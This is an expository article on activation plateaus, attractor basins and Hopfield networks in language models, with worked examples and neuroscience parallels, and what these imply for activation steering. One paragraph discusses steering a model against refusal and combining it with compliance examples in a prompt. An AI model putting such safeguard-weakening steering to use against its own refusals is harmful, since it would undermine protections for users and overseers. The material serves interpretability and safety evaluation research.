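# Attractor Basins in Language Model Activations and Their Consequences for Steering

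## Transformer states, activation steering and what an attractor is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece, of a text. At every stage of processing, it holds a vector of numbers for each token so far. Researchers call this vector an activation, or internal state, and can change it while the model runs. Small changes often barely affect the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in random directions, and the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in their last token and gradually moved the first text's activation toward the second's. For some pairs, the output hardly changed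 at first, then switched abruptly to the output of the second text.

An activation plateau is a range of changes to an activation that have little effect on the output, and a plateau boundary is the narrow zone where the output switches. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the term stable region for the whole set of activations around a point that share nearly the same output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that plateaus also occur in six models newer than GPT-2, from different families.

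This flatness resembles the behaviour of an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small push. Neuroscientists have long used attractors to model memory, for instance in Hopfield networks. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, hypothesise that a language model's layers similarly move disturbed activations back toward regions that yield coherent text. A simpler possibility is that later layers respond weakly to some changes without undoing them. Which explanation is right matters for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations.

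### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer computes two corrections and adds them to what is already there:

x(next layer) = x + a + m

Here x is the vector for one token as it enters the layer, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

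An attention head moves information from one token's residual stream into the stream of a later token, or back into the same token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. It passes the vector through a wide set of simple nonlinear units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off attention between tokens from a chosen layer onward in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the chosen layer was later, though the pattern varied from token to token. They infer that attention mainly gathers context and that the MLPs then refine each token's state. The evidence for this comes from one trained model and is largely qualitative.

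The additive form has a consequence for anyone who disturbs an activation. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector d to x, and write f for everything the layer adds. After the layer, the disturbance is

d(next layer) = d + f(x + d) − f(x)

If the layer's output does not change, d passes through intact. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A displaced state therefore moves back only if later layers write something close to −d. The final prediction can also stay unchanged while d remains in the stream, if d lies in a direction that no later component responds to. Researchers therefore have to examine the stream as well as the output to tell whether the state moved back.

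### Patching and steering

The standard tool for such experiments is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the activation at one layer and one token. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which would normally lead to "Rome", but with the saved activation in place of its own. The remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the saved activation held enough information about the landmark to affect the answer. If the answer doesn't shift, the result is harder to interpret. The information may be elsewhere, and Heimersheim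 and Nanda warn that backup components sometimes take over part of the work of a component that the patch disrupts.

Plateau experiments use the same procedure, except that the inserted vector need not come from any text. Natural activations are produced by real text, while synthetic ones are built by the experimenter, either by blending two natural activations or by drawing random numbers. Synthetic vectors may lie in regions of activation space that no text would reach, so a striking response to one may reveal little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

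Activation steering adds to the state instead of replacing it:

h' = h + m v

In this formula h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and m is the strength (a number, unrelated to the MLP output above). Experimenters usually apply the same addition at every token. The commonest recipe for v is a difference of means:

v = average h over prompts that show a concept − average h over prompts that do not

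Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take each h at the final token of the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues made a refusal vector for Llama 3 8B Instruct this way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, but any other difference between them, such as topic or length, stays in v, so it helps to match the sets carefully. For each concept, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used at least 30 pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

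The usual justification for steering is that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature direction, so moving along it makes the concept more or less present. Bigelow and colleagues say it remains unclear precisely why steering works. If v keeps its original length, steering with a strength of 1 moves the average activation for the second set of prompts exactly onto the average for the first. Individual activations are scattered around those averages, but steering moves each one by the same amount, wherever it started. If the space contains sharp boundaries, steering will therefore move some activations across them and leave others short.

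A representation edit is any direct change to activations, and steering is one kind. Other edits erase the part of an activation along some direction, or clamp that part to a fixed value.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that determines the next state from the present one. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a single stable point, but an attractor can also be a curve of states or a cycle that the system keeps repeating.

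Take a system whose state is one number, with the rule

x(next) = x + 0.25 (x − x³)

Like a transformer layer, this rule keeps the old state and adds a correction. The correction is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a system that starts at one of these fixed points stays there. If the state is pushed from 1 to 0.7, it moves to about 0.79, then 0.86, then 0.92, and continues toward 1. If it is pushed from 0 to 0.01, it moves away from 0 and does not return. The points 1 and −1 are attractors, while 0 is an unstable fixed point. The basin of attraction of 1 is the set of starting states that end at 1, and it includes every number between 0 and about 2.2. A push from 1 to 0.1 therefore has no lasting effect, but a slightly larger push to −0.1 sends the system to −1.

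The slope of the rule measures this behaviour locally. At 1 the slope is 0.5, so each step halves a small gap between two states. At 0 it is 1.25, so each step widens the gap by a quarter. When the state is a vector, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small disturbance across the whole stack. According to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), earlier work with such products covered only simpler kinds of network or small ones of at most 16 layers. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one point, so it cannot by itself predict where the state will end up after a large push.

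It also matters whether a study reports contraction in absolute terms or only relative to the surroundings. Suppose a block of layers doubles distances in one region and quadruples them everywhere else. The region will look like a valley on a map of expansion, even though the states in it move apart. Such a region is more accurately called a low-expansion basin, which is a weaker claim than calling it a basin of attraction. Finlayson and colleagues identify their "attracting basins" largely from relative maps like this, and support the claim of attraction with separate measurements of how synthetic activations change from layer to layer.

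### Why a transformer does not fit the definition

An attractor is defined by what eventually happens when the same rule is applied over and over, without end. A transformer applies each of its layers only once, and each layer has its own weights. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the number of steps between 6 and about 100, and concludes that attractors need finite-time definitions before anyone can look for them across layers.

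Because each layer applies a different function, the activations need not have a fixed point. Layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 would leave unchanged, and even an undisturbed activation changes from layer to layer. A disturbed activation can therefore "return" only by getting closer to the path it would have taken without the disturbance. One way to test for this is to compare the distance between the two paths just after the disturbance with the distance some layers later.

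The small number of steps is a separate problem. In the one-dimensional example, a state that starts at 0.01 belongs to the basin of 1, but after six steps it has reached only about 0.04, so someone watching a six-layer system would see no sign that the state was heading for 1.

Flatness can also arise without repetition. The function tanh(5x), a steep S-shaped curve, maps 0.6 to 0.995 and 0.9 to 0.9998. Applying it once produces two plateaus with a sharp boundary between them, and the nonlinear units in an MLP can combine into similar curves. Because the two outputs are closer together than the inputs were, measuring contraction over a few layers doesn't prove that a model has a stable state it would keep returning to.

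Some authors use a weaker definition of "basin". Nishikawa and colleagues define it as a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, and say they do not mean an attractor basin in the strict sense. Under this definition, every stable region is more or less automatically a basin, whether or not the states inside it move toward one another.

### Depth and generation

Claims about attractors in language models concern two kinds of time. One is depth, the passage from layer to layer within a single run. The other is generation, in which the model produces a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each generation step runs through all the model's layers.

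In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) disturbed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and saw it return close to its original position across later layers, which they describe as "akin to a pseudo-attractor". They observed this in a reduced space with far fewer dimensions than the stream's 4,096. A state can return in the reduced space while remaining displaced in the dimensions it omits, so the result suggests that the disturbance is corrected but doesn't show how completely.

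Wang and colleagues (2025) studied generation instead in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase a text repeatedly, each time starting from the previous paraphrase, and the results settled into repeating cycles. Alternating between prompts or models disturbed the cycles only slightly. The classical definition fits better here in one respect, since the weights stay the same and the process can run indefinitely. In ordinary generation, though, the state is the whole text so far. It grows with every token and, as Farid notes, never returns to an earlier value, so a claim about a loop can only describe the most recent tokens. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that an apparently stable cluster of outputs may be an artifact of random token sampling or of the prompt template.

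Evidence of an attractor across layers is not evidence of one across generation steps, or vice versa. A model could fall into repetitive text because each repetition makes the next more likely, even if no layer pulls its activations toward an attractor. Steering involves both layers and generation steps. The added vector's effect first has to persist through the remaining layers. If it then changes the chosen token, that token stays in the text and influences every later step, even after the experimenter stops steering.

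### What the answer changes for steering

If layers restore displaced states, they erase any push too weak to move an activation across a basin boundary, so a second weak push a few layers later cannot build on the first. Steering then requires moving each activation into the right basin without overshooting it. Finlayson and colleagues draw this conclusion and propose choosing the strength separately for each activation. If later layers merely fail to respond to a weak push, it remains in the residual stream and another push can add to it.

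Bigelow and colleagues explain sudden changes in behaviour without an attractor. In their model, steering strength adds linearly to the log-odds of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative. If the log-odds start at −6 and each unit of strength adds 2, the probability rises from 0.2% to 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The first step looks like a plateau, although it changes the log-odds as much as any other. Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds.

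The difference matters for safety work. Suppose an evaluator steers a model against refusal at low strength and it refuses as before. If the layers have erased the effect of the steering, the model is no closer to complying. On Bigelow and colleagues' account, it is already closer, and a prompt with enough examples of compliance could make it comply.

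## Hopfield networks, continuous attractors and the tests they suggest

A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory. The network recovers from a small change to its state, but a larger change makes it settle into a different state. Its rules are short enough to follow by hand, so it provides a clear standard for judging whether the layers of a language model behave similarly.

### The 1982 network

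Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that would produce a whole stored item from a fragment of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. The network has N units, each of which is on or off. Hopfield mostly wrote these states as 1 and 0, but also considered +1 and −1, which make the algebra simpler. Let s_i be the state of unit i, and let p be a pattern to store, which is a list of N such values. The connection between units i and j has the weight

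w_ij = sum of p_i p_j over all stored patterns

and no unit connects to itself. A pattern in which two units agree raises the weight between them by 1, and a pattern in which they differ lowers it by 1.

The network updates one unit at a time, in random order. The chosen unit adds up its input from the others,

h_i = sum of w_ij s_j over all other units j

and takes the value +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the unit stays as it was.

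Hopfield gave every state of the network an energy:

E = −½ × sum of w_ij s_i s_j over all i and j

The energy is low when most units have the same sign as their input. If unit i, with input h_i, changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by −h_i Δs_i. A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so h_i Δs_i is positive and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy cannot fall forever, and the network must end in a state that no single update would change.

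Hopfield's energy argument requires symmetric weights (w_ij = w_ji) and units that update one at a time. Suppose two units have a weight of 1 between them, and one is at +1 while the other is at −1. If one updates first, it copies the other's value and the network settles. If both update at once, they swap values at every step and never settle. A transformer meets neither condition, because each layer changes all the coordinates of the residual stream at once and nothing in training makes the weights symmetric. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer's activations settle.

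A network without symmetric weights might still settle into a stable state. Hopfield ran networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, and they usually did. All 50 trials of one such network ended in one of two or three states. Occasionally a network fell into a short cycle or wandered within a small region.

A Hopfield network of five units can repair a stored pattern after one unit is flipped. Suppose the network stores only the pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1) and the first unit is flipped to −1. The other four units all have their stored values, so the first unit's input is +4 and it flips back. Each of the other units receives input from three units that match the pattern and one that doesn't, so its input still favours its stored value, by 2, and it doesn't change.

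Flipping the first three units instead gives (−1, −1, +1, +1, −1). The fourth unit receives input from one unit that matches the pattern and three that don't, so its input is −2 and it switches to −1. The fifth unit then receives input only from mismatched units and switches to +1. The network ends at (−1, −1, +1, −1, +1), which is the stored pattern with every sign reversed. This state is as stable as the original because reversing every unit leaves all the products s_i s_j unchanged.

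| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Energy | Where the network ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | stored pattern |
| 1 | −2 | stored pattern |
| 2 | 2 | stored pattern |
| 3 | 2 | mirror pattern |
| 4 | −2 | mirror pattern |
| 5 | −10 | mirror pattern |

The end states alone show one plateau from zero to two flipped units and another from three to five, with a sharp boundary between them.

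Larger networks can store several patterns, but the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield found that recall becomes poor when a network of N units stores more than about 0.15 N patterns. In simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half ended up with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into something quite different. In a network of 30 units with five patterns, starting states that differed from a stored pattern in at most five units led to the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time, but those that differed in 12 units did so only 20% of the time. About 10% of random starts ended in stable states that resembled none of the stored patterns. Finding an end state in a language model would therefore not show that the state represents anything the model has learned.

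### The modern update and attention

Later versions of the network hold far more patterns. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, replaced the on-off units with real numbers and proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The state is now a vector, and the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X. The update is

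new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ state)

The product Xᵀ state contains the dot product of the state with each stored pattern, which measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores, multiplied by β, into positive weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns. Nearly all the weight goes to the best match when β is large, and the weights are almost equal when β is small.

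This rule has an energy too. Apart from a constant, it is

E = −(1/β) log(sum of exp(β × score) over all patterns) + ½ |state|²

where each score is a dot product from Xᵀ state. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the energy to that of a fixed point, though the fixed point may be a saddle, from which a small push can lead away. If one pattern differs strongly from all the others, a fixed point lies close to it, and a single update usually gets very near. Similar patterns can share a fixed point near their average, which the paper calls a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the state moves to the average of them all. As *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out, softmax also prevents exact retrieval. It never gives a pattern a weight of exactly zero, so the other patterns always shift the result slightly.

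An attention head performs nearly the same calculation. It computes a query vector from the current token's activation and compares it with a key vector for each token it can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the head uses to average a third set of vectors, the values. The query corresponds to the state and the keys to the stored patterns, with β equal to 1 divided by the square root of the key dimension. Ramsauer and colleagues call the two calculations equivalent. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* states the match more narrowly, for a single head whose projections leave the vectors unchanged.

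Even an exact match between attention and the Hopfield update would cover only one update, since the next layer has different weights. Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated, but a trained layer may not retrieve a stored pattern. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained attention layers to clean up a corrupted token using the other tokens in the prompt. The layers learned to take a single step down a Hopfield energy, with the prompt's tokens as the stored patterns. For this task, that one step gave better answers than running the update all the way to an attractor, whether that was a prompt token or a spurious energy minimum.

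The patterns are a head's keys, which come from the tokens of the current text and so change with every prompt. Any attractors that attention created would be near things already in the text, so attention is a poor explanation for a stable region that represents a learned concept and appears across many prompts. MLP weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so they are a more natural place to look for fixed memories.

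The residual connection makes the largest difference. A Hopfield update replaces the old state, so a disturbance is gone once the disturbed and original states retrieve the same pattern. An attention head that retrieves the same vector for both only adds it to the residual stream, and the disturbance remains. To shrink it, the layer would have to write something like

η (r − x)

where x is the activation, r is the retrieved pattern and η is a step size between 0 and 1. This is the downhill step for the energy above. The attention formula supplies r, but the −x has to come from the learned weights of the head or from another component, such as the MLP.

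### Two patterns worked through

The smallest useful case has two stored patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a state (a, b). The scores are simply a and b, so the softmax weights are

e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb)) and e^(βb) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

and these are also the two coordinates of the new state. They add up to 1, so after the first update a single number describes the state completely. Let d be the difference between the coordinates, a − b. (This d is one number, unlike the disturbance vector in the earlier formula.) Subtracting one weight from the other gives

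d(next) = tanh(β d / 2)

The state equals the first pattern when d is 1 and the second when d is −1, and it lies halfway between them when d is 0.

With β = 8, a state that leans slightly toward the first pattern, at d = 0.2, moves to 0.66 and then 0.99, while a state at −0.2 moves to −0.66 and then −0.99. The rule is smooth, but its slope falls from 4 at the boundary, d = 0, to about 0.005 at the attractor just below d = 1. One update therefore quadruples a small gap between two states at the boundary, but removes more than 99% of a small push away from the attractor. Larger pushes also shrink, as long as they don't move the state across zero. For example, states at 0.6 and 0.9 move to 0.984 and 0.999 after one update.

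With β = 1, the slope is 0.5 at zero and lower everywhere else. A state that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.42, then 0.21, then 0.10, and every starting state ends at the average of the two patterns. The behaviour changes at β = 2, where the slope at zero is 1. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all patterns, as this network does when β is small, while heads in higher layers more often average over a subset.

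Whether a network has two attractors depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as on β. An attention head with 64-dimensional keys has β = 1/8, which seems far too small for two attractors if the patterns have length 1. If the patterns have length 8, and the state is larger in the same proportion, every dot product is 64 times as large. The network then behaves as it would with β = 8 and patterns of length 1.

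Adding a residual connection to the example changes the result. The rule with β = 8 becomes

d(next) = d + tanh(4d)

and its slope is never below 1. The states at 0.6 and 0.9 move to 1.58 and 1.90, so the gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.31. A graph of the tanh term alone would still show two plateaus, although the states have not come any closer together.

### Line and ring attractors

The attractors discussed so far are isolated points. In a continuous attractor, the resting states form an unbroken line, ring or surface, and the system can stay at any of them. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares a network with two discrete attractors to a ball that falls into one of two valleys, and a continuous attractor to a ball on flat ground. A valley with a level floor is a slightly better comparison, because a ball pushed up the side rolls back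 down, while a ball pushed along the floor stays where it stops.

A system with two numbers is enough to show this:

x(next) = x
y(next) = 0.5 y

If a push moves the state from (0, 0) to (0, 1), y shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on toward 0. A push to (1, 0) lasts, and a second identical push moves the state to (2, 0). After a diagonal push to (1, 1), only y shrinks, so the state returns to the line at (1, 0) instead of its starting point. A ring attractor works the same way with the ends of the line joined, which suits a quantity such as the direction an animal is facing.

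Khona and Fiete describe how a continuous attractor could help a brain store a value despite noise. If each of N neurons receives independent noise, only a share of about √(K/N) falls along a K-dimensional attractor, and the network corrects the rest. For a ring attractor in a circuit of 10,000 neurons, that share is 1%. The network does not correct the noise along the attractor, so the stored value slowly drifts.

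Exact continuous attractors are fragile. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) finds that almost any change to the network breaks an exact ring attractor, although a ring-shaped set of states survives. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, once the input stopped, models of the fruit fly and locust circuits settled within three seconds into one of a limited number of positions, usually the nearest. These imperfections are hard to notice over a short run. If x in the example lost 1% at each step, it would still have about 90% of its value after 10 steps but only 37% after 100.

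If a language model had a line attractor, a steering vector along the line would keep its effect and repeated additions would accumulate, while a vector at right angles to the line would fade. A transformer's residual stream preserves added vectors by default, so a lasting effect is weak evidence of a line attractor. It would be better evidence if vectors in other directions shrank.

### Perturbation experiments in brains

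Neuroscientists have tested these ideas by disturbing living circuits. Khona and Fiete describe a clear case in a premotor area of the mouse brain. Mice had to wait about a second between a cue and one of two responses, and during the delay, activity in this area moved toward one of two states that guided the response. When experimenters disturbed the area, the activity either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. The five-unit network behaves in much the same way.

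Recovery doesn't have to be steady. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits models to activity from this area, and in these models signals first grow along certain directions and only later settle into one of two attractors. The following system also grows before it settles:

x(next) = 0.5 x + 4 y
y(next) = 0.5 y

The only attractor is (0, 0). A state that starts at (0, 1) is at distance 1 from it, and over the next six steps that distance is 4.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8. An experimenter who looked at only the first five steps would see a disturbance larger than the original push at every step, and might conclude that the system amplifies disturbances.

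Experiments on fruit flies provide direct evidence of a ring attractor. In one part of the fly's brain, a single patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly changes direction. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the ring. As it formed, the original patch faded. After they turned the light off, the new patch settled at a normal strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. They observed the drift in darkness so that visual input couldn't be holding the patch in place. If the network only had separate positions competing to be active, the patch would sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away.

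In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) pushed neural activity both along and away from a suspected line attractor. They recorded neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice watching other mice fight, and fitted a model with one slowly changing dimension. They then stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to this dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Activity rose with each pulse and fell only partway back, although it stopped building up after the third. When they stimulated five neurons that contributed to a faster-changing dimension, activity left the line briefly and returned.

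They also moved activity along the line and then pushed it off the line. It returned to its new position instead of the original baseline. A circuit that always relaxes to the same resting level could not do this, so the result is stronger evidence than a simple return.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found similar behaviour in female mice during mating. When they briefly inhibited the circuit in three animals, its activity left the line and then returned to the nearest point on it. The attractor disappeared during the non-receptive phases of the mice's hormonal cycle. A language model's attractors might likewise depend on the kind of prompt.

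Something outside the circuit can also return a disturbed state to its earlier value. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, stimulation made a fly's heading patch jump to a new position. The fly usually turned to compensate, and in 40% of trials this turn brought the patch back to its original position. Later layers of a transformer could similarly recover by attending to earlier tokens that the experimenter didn't change. An experimenter can check for this by holding attention at its undisturbed values.

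Khona and Fiete raise the more general problem that a circuit can confine its activity to a few dimensions and quickly erase disturbances without having any attractor, if another area keeps supplying it with low-dimensional input. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to the orientation of edges share several properties with a ring attractor. But Khona and Fiete think direct input from earlier stages explains these properties better, partly because moving a state along a continuous attractor is slow and vision has to be fast. They also note that a few feedforward steps can correct errors and retrieve memories from fragments. Signals in a transformer pass through the layers in only one direction, so a feedforward explanation should be taken seriously there too.

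Khona and Fiete give the most weight to whether the same set of states persists when conditions change and the relevant input is absent. The mammalian head-direction circuit passes this test, because its activity forms the same ring during waking and REM sleep. Grid cells, which help animals track their location, also keep their relationships to one another during sleep. Place cells, which respond to particular locations, do not keep their relationships over long periods of sleep, and Khona and Fiete consider the case for a place-cell attractor unsettled.

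### Four tests for a transformer

These models and experiments suggest four tests for a language model. The simplest is a test for contraction of nearby states. An experimenter makes small changes to an activation in many directions and measures the distance from the original before and after a block of layers. If the ratio of the distance after to the distance before is below 1 in every direction, the block brings nearby states together. The measurement has to use the residual stream, and it should include both absolute distances and distances relative to the size of the activations. In the residual version of the two-pattern example, the gap grew slightly in absolute terms but fell from 40% to 18% of the states' average size.

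Testing for a return after displacement requires a larger push and more layers. If the layers correct the push, the disturbed and undisturbed runs should end closer together than they were just after it, even if they first move further apart. This should hold across all the residual stream's dimensions. If some displacement remains and the attractor is a line, the remainder should lie along that line, whatever the direction of the original push.

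A model could pass both tests and still have only one end state. In the two-pattern example with β = 1, all states move closer together and every push fades, because every state goes to the average. An experimenter therefore also has to look for separate regions with different end states, for example by starting from many points between two natural activations and comparing the resulting activations in a late layer. If there are several basins, the late-layer activations should form distinct groups with few states in between. An abrupt switch in the model's chosen token isn't enough to show separate basins, because one token's score can overtake another's even when the activations change smoothly.

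Persistence under further updates is the hardest to test, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. An experimenter can check whether a corrected activation stays close to the activation from the undisturbed run in all the remaining layers, but there may be only a few. An experimenter can also feed a block's output back into the same block many times and see whether the activations settle. This applies the same rule repeatedly, as the definition of an attractor requires, but it may give the block inputs that it never received in training. A fixed point found this way may therefore play no part in the model's normal operation.

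A model that passed the other three tests could still be correcting errors in a fixed number of feedforward steps, without an attractor in the strict sense. The difference would hardly matter for a single push within one run, because either way the layers would have removed most of the push by the end.

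## How activation plateaus are measured and where they appear

Researchers measure a plateau by patching larger and larger changes into an early activation and plotting their effect. The shape of the curve depends on the model, the kind of change, and how they measure the effect. Some methods produce a flat stretch even when the model has no plateau.

### Rotating an activation

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length, or norm. To separate the two, Heimersheim and Mendel also ran a version in which the activation turns toward a chosen direction while its norm stays constant. Write a for the activation, |a| for its norm, d for the direction and d⊥ for the part of d at right angles to a. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who use the same method, give the activation after a rotation by angle α as

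a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d⊥ / |d⊥|

If a is (10, 0) and d is (3, 3), then d⊥ is (0, 3). Rotating a by 30 degrees gives (8.7, 5), by 90 degrees gives (0, 10), and by 180 degrees gives (−10, 0), the opposite of the original. The 40-degree rotation that GPT-2 small tolerated is a large disturbance. It keeps 77% of the original vector and adds a perpendicular part 64% as long as the original.

Changing an activation's direction can have quite different effects from changing its norm. In the Pythia family of open language models, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that small changes in direction raised the prediction error up to 42.9 times as much as changes in norm. But changes in norm did more damage on a grammar test, and other kinds of model behaved differently. An experimenter who lets both vary can't tell which one caused a jump. Holding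 the norm constant doesn't create the plateaus, though. *Finding features in transformers* (2026), which tested three newer models, reports consistent results when the experimenters added vectors without holding the norm constant.

### Interpolating between two texts

The other procedure is interpolation between two texts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", an example from Shinkle and Heimersheim. The experimenter saves the last token's activation from each text, A and B, at an early layer, and then runs the first text many times with A replaced by

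A + α(B − A)

where α goes from 0 to 1. All the earlier tokens are identical, so α = 1 reproduces the run on the second text exactly.

A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter vectors. If the two are at right angles, the midpoint is only 71% as long as either. Janiak and colleagues still used straight lines, arguing that in such a high-dimensional space most of them stay close to the sphere on which activations lie. Shinkle and Heimersheim instead moved along an arc and changed the norm smoothly from one endpoint's value to the other's.

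Rotation measures how far an activation can move in a given direction before the output changes, though that direction may not lead to activations that any text would produce. Interpolation tests for a sharp boundary between two activations that real texts produce.

### Measuring the effect

Many experiments use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a change to the activations affects the model's predictions. If p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the change, the KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions stay the same.

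KL divergence grows slowly at first even when the model's scores change at a steady rate. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 98%, which corresponds to log-odds of 4. If each step of a push to the activations lowers the log-odds by 1, the KL divergence after each of the first six steps is 0.01, 0.07, 0.24, 0.60, 1.21 and 2.00, so a graph of it looks flat at first. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) reports this effect. The KL curve still looked like a staircase when activations were changed just before the step that converts them into token scores, where no later layers could flatten the response.

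They therefore preferred the straight-line distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations after the last layer. With this measure, the curve usually starts with a gentle, nearly constant slope, and small pushes do change the final activations. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations of GPT-2 small toward other real activations. On average, the slope stayed within 10% of its starting value for the first 12 units of distance and was steepest at about 21 units. A typical activation at that layer has a norm of about 56.

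Heimersheim and Mendel recorded both measures. In the discussion under their post, Heimersheim adds that the difference between real and random vectors disappeared when they disturbed the 12th and last layer instead of the second. So the layers in between must contribute to the difference, and the final conversion into probabilities does not explain it.

### The random baseline

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a plateau as the connected set of points around an activation whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of the original output. Any continuous function has such a set around every point, so even an untrained network has plateaus under this definition. A flat curve therefore means little by itself, and an experimenter has to compare it with a baseline to show that the flat stretch is longer than expected.

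Real activations have a nonzero average and vary much more in some directions than in others. A random vector drawn evenly from all directions puts most of its length where real activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 small barely responds when its activations are pushed along such a vector. If random vectors were the baseline, almost any direction taken from real data would look special.

Heimersheim and Mendel therefore drew their random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. These random vectors match real activations in average position and spread, but not in any finer structure. For example, if real activations form tight clusters, the normal distribution also fills the gaps between them.

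### The result in GPT-2 small

In this experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and changed the last token's activation as it entered the second of the model's 12 layers. They started from either a real activation or a random one with the same mean and covariance, and rotated it in random directions. The plateau of about 40 degrees appeared only around real activations. The KL divergence began to rise immediately when they rotated random ones.

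Both curves use KL divergence, so its slow initial rise can't by itself explain the gap between them. Both also use random directions. They differ in their starting points, and GPT-2 small's output changes less when the perturbation starts from an activation produced by text than from a statistically similar synthetic activation.

The post presents this as an early result and asks readers to suggest trivial explanations. It concedes that the comparison might only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training data.

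### Jumps between pairs of texts

Janiak and colleagues looked for boundaries between real activations, in models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They interpolated after the first layer, at the last token, and measured

d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

where F stands for all the remaining layers, applied to the rest of the first text, and gives the last token's activation after the final layer. To compare pairs, they divided d(α) by its value at α = 1, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

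One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". Qwen2-0.5B's top predictions for them are "quiet" and "a". The curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between, and the difference in score between the two predicted words changed in a similar way. Another pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text with "dust" instead of "mist". That curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the texts in the first pair lie in different stable regions and those in the second pair lie in the same one.

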